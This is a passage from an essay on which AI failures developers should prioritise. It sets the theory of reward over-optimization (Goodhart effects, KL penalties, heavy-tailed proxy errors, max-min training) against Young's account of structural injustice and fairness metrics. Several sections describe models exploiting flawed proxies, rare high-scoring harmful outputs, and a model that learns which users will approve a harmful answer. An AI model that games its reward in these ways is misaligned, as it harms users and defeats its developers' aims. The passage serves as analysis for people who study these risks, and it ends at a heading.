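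The safety of random behaviour is partly an assumption about the setting. The assumption is plausible for an agent that has to work to gain influence, as on the grid, but random inputs to the controls of an aircraft in flight would crash it. The theorem covers situations in which doing nothing useful is also fairly harmless.

In those situations, the information that a safe proxy must contain about the designer's true preferences is at least D/a bits. Here a measures how attainable outcomes are. It is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. (It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold and a coin whose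 probability is roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal.)

The designer has to identify a safe outcome, which takes about D bits. That outcome may be unattainable, so the proxy must also specify a second, a third and so on, until the list includes one the agent can reach. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the list needs about a million entries.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.001 for arbitrary goals, D in the formula is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance, the designer must supply at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A company could provide that much, but Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be vastly larger. They suggest that specifying one outcome of the coding agent's work, a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the plan might have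 to list millions or billions of such outcomes. The theorem proves the formula, but their conclusion that safety takes a prohibitive amount of information depends on these estimates.

It also assumes that the agent cannot learn from examples. In the main theorem, knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. But a person who dislikes one blackout presumably dislikes the next one too. A second theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, though not between groups, and D/a keeps the same form, with a now referring to whole groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this generalization helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. This is the weakest step in the argument. If some broad group of safe outcomes were almost always attainable, such as those in which the grid carries on as before,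 a would be close to 1 and the long contingency plan would be unnecessary.

The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective once, in advance, and that the agent keeps maximizing it. Developers give most deployed models a limited amount of training and then freeze them. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such models behave as if they were maximizing anything.

### How far a search can move

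Limited optimization can be useful even with a poor proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer supplies, some combination of proxy and optimization pressure does better than random behaviour, provided that some of the policies that look equally good in advance would turn out better than others. The three answers show the same pattern, with quality highest at n = 4.

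Developers usually limit the search by penalizing a model for moving away from its ordinary behaviour, measured by KL divergence. A model that now always gives an answer it used to give once in 1,000 times has moved by the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Gans derives the best policy under such a penalty, which is the e^(βr) formula from Shapira and colleagues' paper. A heavier penalty means a smaller β. With the three answers, average quality peaks at 0.862 when β is about 28 and drops below the original 0.743 once β passes 121. The penalty slows the bad answer's rise without changing its rank, so setting the penalty too low causes the same failure as drawing too many samples.

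When the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, a search of limited strength can change average quality by only a limited amount. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if the standard deviation is σ, a model that moves K nats from its starting point can raise the average by at most σ√(2K). The same proof with the signs reversed gives the same limit on the loss. A model that moves 2 nats can therefore raise or lower the average by at most two standard deviations, however bad its proxy is.

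The amount of data sets a second ceiling. If people have made M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is also at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, that is about 5.2 standard deviations, and doubling it would take more than 10^22 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow in step with the logarithm of pM, because a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger one risks optimizing the proxy's mistakes. Their formula closely fitted tests with language models, but their model makes over-optimization fairly mild. It assumes that an answer nobody has compared is of average quality in expectation, so searching beyond what the data supports yields answers that are, on average, no worse than ordinary ones.

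### Rare errors of enormous size

A small K does not protect people if the proxy's errors are occasionally enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as true quality plus an error. The error is light-tailed if the probability of large errors falls at least as fast as some exponential curve, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

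Suppose errors have a heavy tail, so that the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t². A model could behave normally 99,999 times in 100,000 and otherwise give an answer whose error exceeds a million. This raises its average score by at least 10 but moves the model only about 0.00015 nats, so the penalty is negligible. Average quality hardly changes, because almost all the answers are the same as before. If the model gives answers with even larger errors, even less often, the gain in score stays the same and the penalty shrinks towards zero. With a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, Aouad and colleagues' inequality implies that a gain of 10 would require a move of at least 50 nats.

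Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed case catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here "catastrophic" means only that the model ends up no better than it started, which is a weaker sense than in Marklund and colleagues' paper. Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises quality without limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly reports that more optimization helps when true quality has the heavier tail. As the error's tail gets heavier by comparison, optimization becomes useless and then harmful, at least for the families of distributions that researchers have worked out.

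Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of samples with two small reward models, and most of the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would score as highly as possible. If a chatbot gave the best of these responses 1% of the time, it would move more than 13 nats from its original output distribution and raise its average score by less than 0.03. At least for these models, occasionally giving very high-scoring responses gains little.

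Independence is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. Gans's three answers show why it matters. Their scores lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot have heavy tails, yet strong optimization still fails because the proxy's errors most favour the worst answer. The proxy underrates the good answer by 0.28 and the mediocre one by 0.12, and overrates the bad one by 0.24.

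### When the starting point is itself a copy

A penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour works only as well as the behaviour used as the baseline. For language models, the baseline is a model trained to imitate people, and such an imitator gives small probabilities to things that people would never do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this undermines the guarantee. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the imitator takes it 1% of the time because it is uncertain whether the person would. An agent that matches the imitator, also taking the action 1% of the time, incurs no penalty, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

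Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that weighs every pattern a computer could generate and favours simple ones. In a situation unlike any in its data, it cannot rule out simple behaviour, and seeking the highest score is simple to describe. The agent can therefore wait for something new to happen and then pursue a nearly maximal score with little penalty. More data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep happening. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, which would avoid the problem in theory, but the version with guarantees takes too much computation to run.

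### Training against the worst plausible score

Another way to limit the damage is to train for a range of possible rewards rather than trust a single proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume only that the true reward has some correlation ρ with the proxy on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before training. Many rewards satisfy that assumption. They use max-min training to look for the policy that does best under whichever of these rewards is least favourable to it.

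If the true reward is among them, the method comes with a guarantee. The improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

ρP − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − P²),

where P is the new policy's average proxy score on a standardized scale. χ² measures how far the policy has moved, and it grows very quickly when the policy often does things that the reference policy seldom did. The guarantee therefore rewards a higher proxy score but takes away a great deal for reaching it through rare behaviour.

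With Gans's three answers, the policy with the best guarantee gives the good answer about 95.5% of the time, the bad one 4.5%, and the mediocre one never. This too is a calculation from Gans's numbers, and the policy is the same for any positive ρ up to 0.99. Average quality is 0.878, higher than best-of-N selection achieves at any n. The good and bad answers each become about twice as common as before, whereas strong selection makes the bad answer more than 40 times as common.

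Liu and colleagues tested max-min training in five settings, including simulated traffic control, a simulated pandemic and language model training. It had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy but relies on one proxy, and it stayed competitive on the true reward.

However, the guarantee has a large gap because it does not cover actions that the reference policy never takes, and the argument from optimization pressure is about exactly such new strategies. Correlation on past behaviour gives no information about these actions, so their worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low. When trained policies took such actions in the tests, Liu and colleagues left those runs out of the worst-case scores and reported separately how often they occurred.

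Developers also have to choose ρ without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues picked values between 0.3 and 0.9 by trying several and keeping the one with the best worst-case result, and they know of no principled method. If the set of plausible rewards is too broad, the policy may become too cautious to be useful. Developers can narrow the set by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, but this helped less when the true reward included features left out of training.

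### One utility for everybody

Max-min training is a version of maximin, but it protects against a mistaken guess about what the designer wants, not against bad outcomes for the worst-off person or group. The other models also don't distinguish between people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's human has one utility function, Marklund and colleagues' designer has one true reward, and Kwa and colleagues add a single error to a single measure of quality. The theorems therefore cover losses in these quantities but not who bears them.

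The bad answer's quality of 0.4 could mean that every user has a 40% chance of finding it acceptable, or that 40% of users always find it acceptable and the other 60% never do. The model gives the same results in both cases, including an average of 0.466 at n = 100. Someone who cares about fairness would see the two cases very differently, particularly if other services also failed that 60%.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an attribute can be the well-being of one group of people. If the proxy omits that group's well-being, and maintaining it uses resources that could raise the score, optimization will push it towards its minimum, as it would any other omitted attribute. But the model takes the list of omitted attributes as given, so predicting which groups a developer will fail to measure requires evidence about institutions and the people they have overlooked before.

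## The argument from structural disadvantage

Iris Marion Young wanted to explain how people can suffer an injustice when nobody they deal with has behaved badly. Himmelreich and Lim retell her best-known example in *AI and Structural Injustice*. Sandy, a fictional single mother, has to move out when a property developer buys her building. She can't afford a flat near her job, so she chooses one 45 minutes away and spends her savings on a car for the commute. Then the new landlord asks for three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has, and she and her children may become homeless. The landlords, the developer and the bank's staff may all have treated her decently and obeyed the law.

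### Injustice without a wrongdoer

*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) defines structural injustice as existing when people's combined actions within institutions put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving other people power or plenty. Sandy's case therefore counts as structural injustice only if tenants like her face the threat as a class and other people gain from the arrangements that produce it. Tenants in her position who never lose their homes live under the same threat, so the definition covers them too, although a count of evictions would leave them out.

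Young's main real-world example is the clothing industry. In many factories, girls as young as 13 or 14 work 10 to 16 hours a day in peak season, often for less than the legal minimum wage. Well-known retailers seldom own the factories. In one supply chain that Young describes, the American retailer J.C. Penney buys from an importer, the importer buys from a Philippine exporter, and the exporter hires a contractor who divides the work among smaller factories and people sewing at home. A factory owner near the bottom of such a chain may truthfully say that raising wages would lose them the next order.

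Some people in the industry are plainly guilty, and Young wants courts to punish owners who break labour law and thugs who beat workers. But for each factory that closes, two more are likely to open elsewhere, so punishment changes little for the workers. She therefore describes a second kind of responsibility. Ordinary liability concerns a finished event, such as a robbery. It separates the guilty from everyone else and treats the background to the event as normal. Under her *social connection model*, everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares responsibility for it, including shoppers and others who only follow its normal rules. They have a duty to join others in changing the process, whether or not anyone can trace a particular harm to them.

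Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, list several critics of this model. Martha Nussbaum disputes Young's claim that such responsibility has nothing to do with blame, and it seems odd to excuse a company that has known about an injustice for years and done nothing. Others find the model vague. If almost everyone is responsible, a software company may reasonably ask what it in particular should do. Young's answer is to consider how much power someone has over the process, how much they benefit from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can already act together. These considerations don't settle how much anyone must do, but they imply that a company that designs a loan algorithm has to do more than a person who applies for the loan.

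### From housing to algorithms

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh adapts Sandy's story to software in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022). A technology company moves into a city and drives up the cost of housing. Mandy, a low-paid single mother, receives an eviction notice and can't find another home she can afford. Under public pressure, the company arranges low-interest loans and uses an algorithm to allocate them. The algorithm satisfies equality of opportunity, a standard measure of fairness that requires applicants who would repay to have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. Mandy gets the maximum loan, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice. But rents stay high, and Mandy will probably sink into debt.

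Kasirzadeh argues that most fairness measures compare how much of some good, such as loans or accurate predictions, each group receives, and leave out why people need it. The story shows that a fair allocation can be inadequate, but fairness in allocation still matters. An algorithm that turned down creditworthy people because of their race would add a second injustice to the first. Kasirzadeh accepts this and treats the two approaches as complements.

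Fairness measures also leave out people who never apply. Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, points out that applying for a job or a loan takes psychological, social and economic resources. People who lack them never enter the data, so an algorithm can treat every applicant fairly and still miss the people in the worst position.

Someone also has to choose the measure. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, became the standard example after the news organization ProPublica examined it in 2016. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program labelled Black people high risk about twice as often as white people. Its defenders replied that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend in both groups.

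A made-up example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose that police will rearrest 50 of the 100 people in one group and 20 of the 100 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group and is right about 30 of them. It flags 20 in the second and is right about 12. In each group, 60% of the people it flags will be rearrested, and it flags 60% of the people whom police will rearrest. But it wrongly flags 20 of the other 50 people in the first group, or 40%, and only 8 of the other 80 in the second, or 10%. We cannot calculate which of these comparisons matters most. And as Himmelreich and Lim note, crime data reflect how police work as well as how people behave, so the difference between 50 and 20 may partly result from injustice.

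Lin and Chen therefore define AI bias by its social effects: it exists when an AI system interacts with other social factors to worsen existing inequalities, so that some people face more undeserved burdens and others gain unearned benefits. They trace this interaction through the development of medical AI, starting with the choice of a problem. Cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much American research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, a disease of similar severity that mostly affects Black people. Money and data attract developers, so products for cystic fibrosis are more likely to exist, even though a test of any single product for racial bias could find nothing wrong.

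A wealthy hospital may use a diagnostic program to assist its doctors, while a poor one may rely on the same program because it has too few doctors. Their patients then get unequal care even though the software is equally accurate in both hospitals.

Developers can contribute to such patterns through ordinary decisions. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies Young's ideas to benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare their models. Each company has a sensible reason to compete on the tests that customers recognize. But Kraft and two colleagues had earlier analysed 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that several contained too many questions about men and about Western places. A company that tunes its models to those tests may unintentionally neglect other users.

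### What a technical fix can do

One of Lin and Chen's own examples suggests that better software can help, though critics who hold this view sometimes write as if it were irrelevant. Patients who are poor or not white report more knee pain than doctors can explain from their X-rays. Pierson and colleagues trained a model on images from a racially and economically diverse group to predict how much pain patients reported, instead of how severe a doctor would judge the X-ray to be. The model explained much more of the difference in pain than the standard medical grading did. The X-rays contained information that was missing from the clinical guidelines, which researchers had developed decades earlier mostly from white British patients.

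In this case, changing what the model predicts corrected a fault carried over from earlier medicine. The change did not give anyone health insurance or a nearer hospital, and it helps patients only if clinics use it. A technical fix can remove the software's own contribution to an injustice, and sometimes expose another cause of it, but it cannot change circumstances such as Mandy's rent.

A harder case is software that works as its makers intend. Insurers commonly hold that a premium is fair if it matches the customer's expected claims. Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, discuss a driver with a low-paid job and a chaotic schedule who must commute through statistically dangerous neighbourhoods. An insurer that tracks driving will charge this person more. Even if the prediction is perfectly accurate, the higher premium makes a poor person poorer. Black Americans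 are more likely to be poor, so they bear more of this cost.

Kassam and Marino would judge the algorithm by whether its use deepens or reduces racial inequality. That standard fits Young's account better than equal error rates do, but it is much harder to apply. A developer can calculate error rates in an afternoon, but the social effects of a pricing system may take years to appear and are hard to separate from the effects of many other causes.

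### Three grounds for putting a group first

Writers on this subject often give several reasons at once for attending to a particular group. In the Belfer Center essay, Rigot describes people at the margins as historically oppressed, lacking legal protection today, and absent when companies design the products they use. All three may be true of the same people, but each reason needs different evidence and requires different things of a developer.

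A government that once seized a group's land may owe the group compensation even if it has since prospered. But the seizure alone doesn't show that a chatbot's mistakes will hurt members of the group more than other users. Himmelreich and Lim distinguish the causes that started a disadvantage from the causes that maintain it. Slavery and legal segregation caused much of the disadvantage of Black Americans, while poverty and social norms now help maintain it. Young's forward-looking responsibility mainly concerns the maintaining causes. A company founded last year had no part in segregation, but its products can still add to the poverty that segregation left behind.

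Present vulnerability concerns how much damage one more failure would do. A wrong answer about tenants' rights does little harm to someone who can check it with a lawyer, but it could cost Sandy her home. Even someone who cares only about total welfare can accept this reason, since a bigger loss reduces the total more. It also applies to people who have suffered no injustice, such as a wealthy man recovering from a stroke. Explaining why Sandy's vulnerability is unjust and his is only unfortunate requires something like Young's account of how hers came about.

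Excluding people from decisions can be wrong even when the results are good. Young calls it *domination* when institutions prevent people from taking part in decisions about the conditions they live under, and Naudts applies the idea to digital systems. Himmelreich and Lim imagine an employer who secretly uses AI to track workers' diet and exercise and serves them lunches that improve their health. More accurate tracking would make the lunches healthier, but the arrangement would be no more acceptable, because the employer still should have asked the workers.

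Exclusion alone, though, picks out too many people, because hardly anyone outside a few companies has a say in how chatbots work. Exclusion is a more serious complaint for people who have no other way to influence a company. Rigot observes that the people whose cases she documents are rarely wealthy and mostly live outside the American and British markets, so a company loses little money by ignoring them.

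### Whether everyone benefits

Rigot also claims that starting from these cases leads to better products for everybody. Her research with the human rights organization ARTICLE 19 led the dating app Grindr to offer discreet icons, which make the app look like a calculator or a calendar so that police may overlook it when they search a phone. At first the feature was fully available only in countries that Grindr considered high risk. It was so popular that the company later offered it free worldwide, because people in safer places also have reasons to keep their dating private. Rigot adds that other security features based on the same research increased the number of users.

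Her reasoning is similar to the cryptographer's. A disguise that gets past a police officer will probably also get past a nosy colleague. The reasoning holds only when other users want the same protection, or at least lose nothing by it. Strict identity checks, for instance, protect some users from impostors but endanger others who must stay anonymous. Improving a chatbot in one language also uses time and money that could have gone into another.

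Rigot chose Grindr's icons as a success story, so they can't show how often such designs succeed. But the argument from justice doesn't depend on their success. If such designs always succeeded, companies would have a commercial reason to design for marginalized users first, and nobody would need to persuade them that they had an obligation to do so.

### How the argument differs from maximin

Both maximin and the argument from structural disadvantage conflict with the idea that enough small benefits can make up for any harm. Himmelreich and Lim illustrate that idea with a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones has had an accident in the transmission room of a television station and will suffer an hour of excruciating pain unless the station interrupts a football match that millions are watching. If we add up pleasure and pain, the pleasure of a big enough audience could outweigh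 Jones's pain. Maximin supports rescuing him, but the case doesn't depend on his social position, since he could own the station.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, use a wage example to separate the two ideas. Six people earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour. In one version, members of two groups alternate from the lowest wage to the highest. In the other, the marginalized group earns the three lowest wages. Maximin ranks the two versions equally, because the lowest wage is 10 euros in both.

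A larger example shows the disagreement more clearly. Groups A and B each have 100 members, and institutions already serve B badly. Each person's score measures how well a service treats them. Everyone scores 8 except the twenty people in the second column.

| Case | Who does badly | Lowest score | Average in A | Average in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 people in A and 10 in B, who get 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
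| 2 | 20 people in B, who get 2 | 2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 20 people in B, who get 3 | 3 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

Maximin ranks cases 1 and 2 equally. So does leximin, a refinement that breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on, because both cases contain the same 200 scores. The structural argument favours case 1. As one test, Hertweck and colleagues propose comparing the worst-off 5% of each group. These people score 2 in both groups in case 1, but 8 in A and 2 in B in case 2.

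Maximin and the structural test conflict directly in case 3. Maximin ranks it above case 1 because its lowest score is 3 instead of 2. The structural test still ranks case 1 higher because everyone who does badly in case 3 belongs to B.

Some people will object that the structural test gives weight to something morally irrelevant. *Social groups and normative individualism* discusses this kind of scepticism, which holds that morality concerns individuals, not groups. On this view, someone who scores 2 is no worse off because the other nineteen belong to the same group. Many public health researchers take the opposite view. *Inequality in political philosophy and in epidemiology* (2014) quotes epidemiologists who define equity as the absence of *systematic* disparities between more and less advantaged groups, not the absence of all disparities.

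A sceptic about groups still has two reasons to care about the difference. One is that the pattern is evidence of a cause. If twenty failures were distributed at random among these 200 people, all of them would occur in B only about once in three million times. Something about the service or its surroundings is probably producing the failures, and it will continue to.

The other reason is that disadvantages accumulate, which Himmelreich and Lim regard as a central feature of structural injustice. Suppose people rely on five services that fail independently of one another. If all five resemble case 1, about 16 of the 200 people will get bad treatment from at least two of them. If all five resemble case 2, about 26 people will, all of them in B. Each service fails 20 people either way, but more people suffer repeated failures when the failures always fall on the same group.

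John Rawls, the philosopher most associated with maximin, would probably side with the structural argument. Under his *difference principle*, social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He illustrates it with the average prospects of social classes, not with the single worst-off person, and he ranks fair equality of opportunity above it. Hertweck and colleagues interpret this ranking as a filter. One first discards distributions that result from unfair opportunities and then applies the difference principle to the rest. If unequal opportunities explain why all the bad scores go to B, the filter removes cases 2 and 3 and leaves only case 1.

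Young's larger disagreement with Rawls is about who has to act. In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, McKeown says that since Rawls, people have tended to see state institutions as mainly responsible for justice. She develops Young's view that individuals are responsible too.

Computer scientists often apply maximin to group averages, as when a training method concentrates on the group with the highest error. This differs from applying maximin to individuals. The group rule favours case 1, where the lower average is 7.4, over case 3, where it is 7.0. But Hertweck and colleagues show that the group rule can miss the people who are worst off. If twenty members of A got 0 and the other eighty got 10, A's average would be 8, and the rule would prioritise raising B's average over helping those twenty.

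### Closing a gap by making people worse off

The preference for case 1 can't be absolute. If the twenty people in B got 5 instead of 3, B's average would be 7.4, the same as in case 1. If they got 6 or 7, both groups would be worse off on average in case 1. Choosing it anyway for the sake of equality would be *levelling down*, closing a gap by making people worse off without helping anyone enough to justify it.

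If a chatbot is 95% accurate for most users and 70% accurate for a minority, its developer could satisfy a strict rule of equal accuracy by lowering accuracy to 70% for everyone. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell object to such rules and propose "levelling up", which Hertweck and colleagues describe as requiring a minimum level of performance for every group. If the minimum were 90%, the developer would have to improve the chatbot's answers for the minority, and making them worse for everyone else would not help it comply.

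A gap of five points might remain, and Hertweck and colleagues think people can reasonably disagree about whether it would be unjust. Young's definition suggests judging the gap by its effects, so the minimum is too low if the gap leaves the minority exposed to evictions or missed diagnoses that other users avoid. The objection to levelling down is also weaker where people compete. Making a chatbot worse for the majority doesn't help the minority, but if a hiring program overrates applicants from one group, correcting the error gives other applicants a better chance of getting the job.

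### Which groups count

The injustice in case 2 is visible only because somebody has sorted the 200 people into A and B, and a different sorting could hide it. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of four groups and approves 20 from Black women, 60 from Black men, 60 from white women and 20 from white men. An auditor who compares Black with white applicants, or women with men, finds a 40% approval rate for both groups. In 2018, Michael Kearns and colleagues used the term *fairness gerrymandering* for cases like this, in which a model passes a fairness test for every listed group but not for the intersections of those groups.

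Testing the intersections as well would catch this lender. But the number of subgroups doubles with every yes-or-no attribute the auditor adds. Ten attributes give 1,024 subgroups, so a test on 100,000 people would have an average of about 98 in each. Twenty attributes give more than a million subgroups, and most would be empty.

In *(Un)Fairness in AI*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Youjin Kong describes the resulting dilemma. An auditor who keeps dividing groups ends up with single individuals, and comparisons between groups lose their meaning. An auditor who stops earlier has to decide which attributes are relevant, and an arbitrary choice is itself a kind of gerrymandering. (Kong uses the word more broadly than Kearns and colleagues do.) Some researchers would keep only the attributes that make a statistically measurable difference to the outcome. Kong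 replies that statistics can't detect a difference that nobody recorded. Airport scanners sort travellers into male and female, and they have flagged Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary, as a security risk. Data with only those two categories could never show that nonbinary travellers are being flagged.

Kong also argues that equal rates are not enough for fairness, even with the right subgroups. If 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy department that admits a third of each group, it admits 10 white men and 1 Black woman. Equal rates therefore leave the department as unrepresentative as before. Kong would give the Black women a better chance of admission. This conclusion depends on the premise that it is morally acceptable to give some applicants worse odds so that the profession can change, which many people reject.

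Young's way of defining groups avoids some of the endless division. Ferguson (2026), in *Justice and the politics of identity*, finds that Young's focus shifted from groups as identities towards the structures that create unjust positions. The group that matters in Sandy's story is low-paid tenants without savings, who may be of any race or sex. On this approach, an auditor should treat Black women as a separate group where they face obstacles that Black men and white women do not, and should stop dividing when further division makes no difference to the obstacles. This rule is workable, but applying it takes knowledge of housing, policing or medicine that the test results don't contain.

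The argument also leaves open who should judge. Lin and Chen want marginalized people to help choose which problems AI developers work on, and they recommend citizens' assemblies whose members are representative of the population and have time to study an issue. Such an assembly would be more legitimate than a company's engineers acting alone. But if it had 100 members, a group that makes up 5% of the population would have about five of them, and the rest could overlook that group's problems just as the engineers did. Reserving extra seats for disadvantaged groups would help, though someone must first decide which groups those are. Developers also need a way for people outside the chosen groups to report failures, because a traveller who fits neither of the scanner's categories may be the first person to notice that a category is missing.

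## Which failures each argument puts first

A developer with a month to work on worst cases will use it differently depending on which argument they accept. The table shows what follows from each.

| | Optimization pressure | Structural disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| What marks out a failure | It raises the score, and the search can reach it | It falls more often, or more heavily, on a group that institutions already serve badly |
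| Whether its base rate matters | Very little, if the search is strong enough to find it | Yes, because the rate in each group is part of the complaint |
| As models grow more capable | More harmful ways to score well come within reach | Errors may become rarer, but people rely on the system more and have fewer alternatives |
| A good test | A deliberate search for harmful outputs that score well | A comparison of how often each group meets a failure and what it costs them |
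| A repair | A better score or a weaker search | Better service for the group, redress for past errors and a way to appeal |
| When to stop looking | When there is good reason to think that no harmful option within reach outscores the harmless ones | When the remaining gaps no longer expose the group to losses that others avoid, and only until circumstances change |
| What would refute the claim | Evidence that the harm doesn't raise the score, that the search can't reach it, or that nothing is searching | Evidence that the group fares no worse, or an argument that its position is not unjust |

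### Tests, repairs and stopping points

The tests differ so much because one kind of failure is far rarer than the other. If a harmful output comes up once in a million answers, a random test of 1,000 answers has a 0.1% chance of including it. So a tester has to search for high scores, as the optimizer will, and then check how the system got them. A gap between groups is much easier to find by sampling. If a model errs on 12% of one group and 4% of another, a comparison of 200 people from each has roughly an 85% chance of showing a statistically significant difference.

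The harder part of that comparison is knowing which groups to compare and how an error harms them. In its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the United Nations asks companies to consult the people they may affect, allowing for language and other barriers. When that is impossible, it asks them to consult independent experts such as human rights defenders.

Repairs differ in whether they must address past harm. Replacing a flawed score addresses the cause that the optimization argument identifies, but a company that has wrongly refused people benefits for two years still owes them something, even if its new model makes no mistakes. Under the United Nations principles, companies should prevent potential harms and remedy actual ones, for example by apologizing or paying compensation. Like the disadvantage argument, the principles don't let a company offset a failure to respect human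 rights by promoting them elsewhere.

More capable models make exploits easier to find, but their effect on disadvantaged groups could go either way. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate from 12% to 3% for a disadvantaged group and from 4% to 1% for everyone else. The gap shrinks from eight percentage points to two, but the group still suffers three times as many errors per person. If the office using the model then dismisses the staff who used to correct its mistakes, each remaining error may do more damage.

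LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, hypothesizes that alignment will become harder as models become more general, spread to more settings and affect a wider variety of people, partly because these people want incompatible things. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, avoids most of this difficulty because it has a narrow goal and few people have a direct stake in how it pursues that goal.

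A developer can sometimes stop looking for exploits because the product optimizes only weakly. If a product draws 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of a one-in-a-million exploit rises to at most about 16 in a million. That limit no longer holds if the company later trains the model on the same score. Developers also need to repeat the search for disadvantage. The United Nations asks for new assessments before major changes and at regular intervals, because people's circumstances change even when the product doesn't.

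### Four invented failures

The following failures rank differently under the two arguments. To keep severity out of the comparison for now, suppose each failure costs the person it affects a month's income.

1. *The rare exploit.* One output in a million raises the score by doing harm.
2. *The benefits model.* A model that nobody is retraining wrongly refuses benefits to 12% of eligible applicants from a disadvantaged group and 4% of other eligible applicants.
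3. *The approved answer.* A harmful answer wins the approval of 2% of users.
4. *The random fault.* Something goes wrong in one case in 10,000. It doesn't raise any score, and it is no more common or costly in one group than in another.

The optimization argument gives the rare exploit high priority if developers are going to train hard on the score. The exploit starts at one in a million outputs, so training that samples ten million will come across it about ten times. How common it then becomes depends on how much extra score it earns. In the selection formula, an advantage of βΔ = 7 raises it to only about one in 900 outputs, while an advantage of 14 raises it to more than half. The disadvantage argument gives no reason to prioritize the exploit, because the description doesn't specify who gets hurt.

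The benefits model reverses this. Suppose 100,000 eligible people apply, 10,000 of them from the disadvantaged group, and the model wrongly refuses 1,200 people in the group (12%) and 3,600 others (4%). Optimization may have helped create this gap, because minimizing average error gives the group only a tenth of the weight. But nobody is training the model any more, so nothing is pushing the error rates up, and the optimization argument gives no reason to fix the gap urgently.

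The disadvantage argument puts the benefits model first, even though three-quarters of the people the model wrongly refuses are outside the disadvantaged group. Someone who wanted only to reduce the number of errors might start with those 3,600 people. The reason to start with the 1,200 inside the group is that each member is three times as likely to be wrongly refused and probably faces similar risks elsewhere.

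Training makes the approved answer common, as the optimization argument requires, only if the model can tell which users will approve. Suppose the harmful answer scores one point more than a harmless one with 2% of users and one point less with everyone else. Its average score is then 0.96 points lower, so a model that treats all users alike will learn to avoid it. Williams and colleagues' model could identify the approving users from cues in the conversation.

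Neither argument gives random faults special priority, but they still matter because heavy use makes even rare faults occur often. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day. A fault that affects one query in 10,000 would occur about 100,000 times in a billion queries, but a test of 1,000 queries would have less than a 10% chance of catching it.

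Jones and colleagues' method addresses this problem. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model will misbehave, even if the answer it happens to give is harmless. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they can use a small test to forecast the result of a much larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

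The method assumes that the model stays the same and that real queries resemble the test queries, so it suits the random fault well. It could also estimate how common the rare exploit is now, but not how common it will become with further training.

The next table compares the two orders with a simple count of the people harmed at today's rates.

| Failure | People harmed per million cases today | Optimization pressure | Structural disadvantage |
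|---|---|---|---|
| Rare exploit | 1 | High priority, if training on the score will continue | No special priority |
| Benefits model | 48,000 | No special priority | First |
| Approved answer | Up to 20,000 | High priority, if the model can identify the users | Depends on who the users are |
| Random fault | 100 | No special priority | No special priority |

Ranking failures by how often they occur today puts the rare exploit last. The optimization argument could put it first, because its current rate is a poor guide to its rate after training. Whether the exploit or the approved answer ranks higher depends on how soon training finds each one and how much the model gains from it. A developer might reasonably start with the approved answer, because the model can find it with much less searching.

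### Who the 2% are

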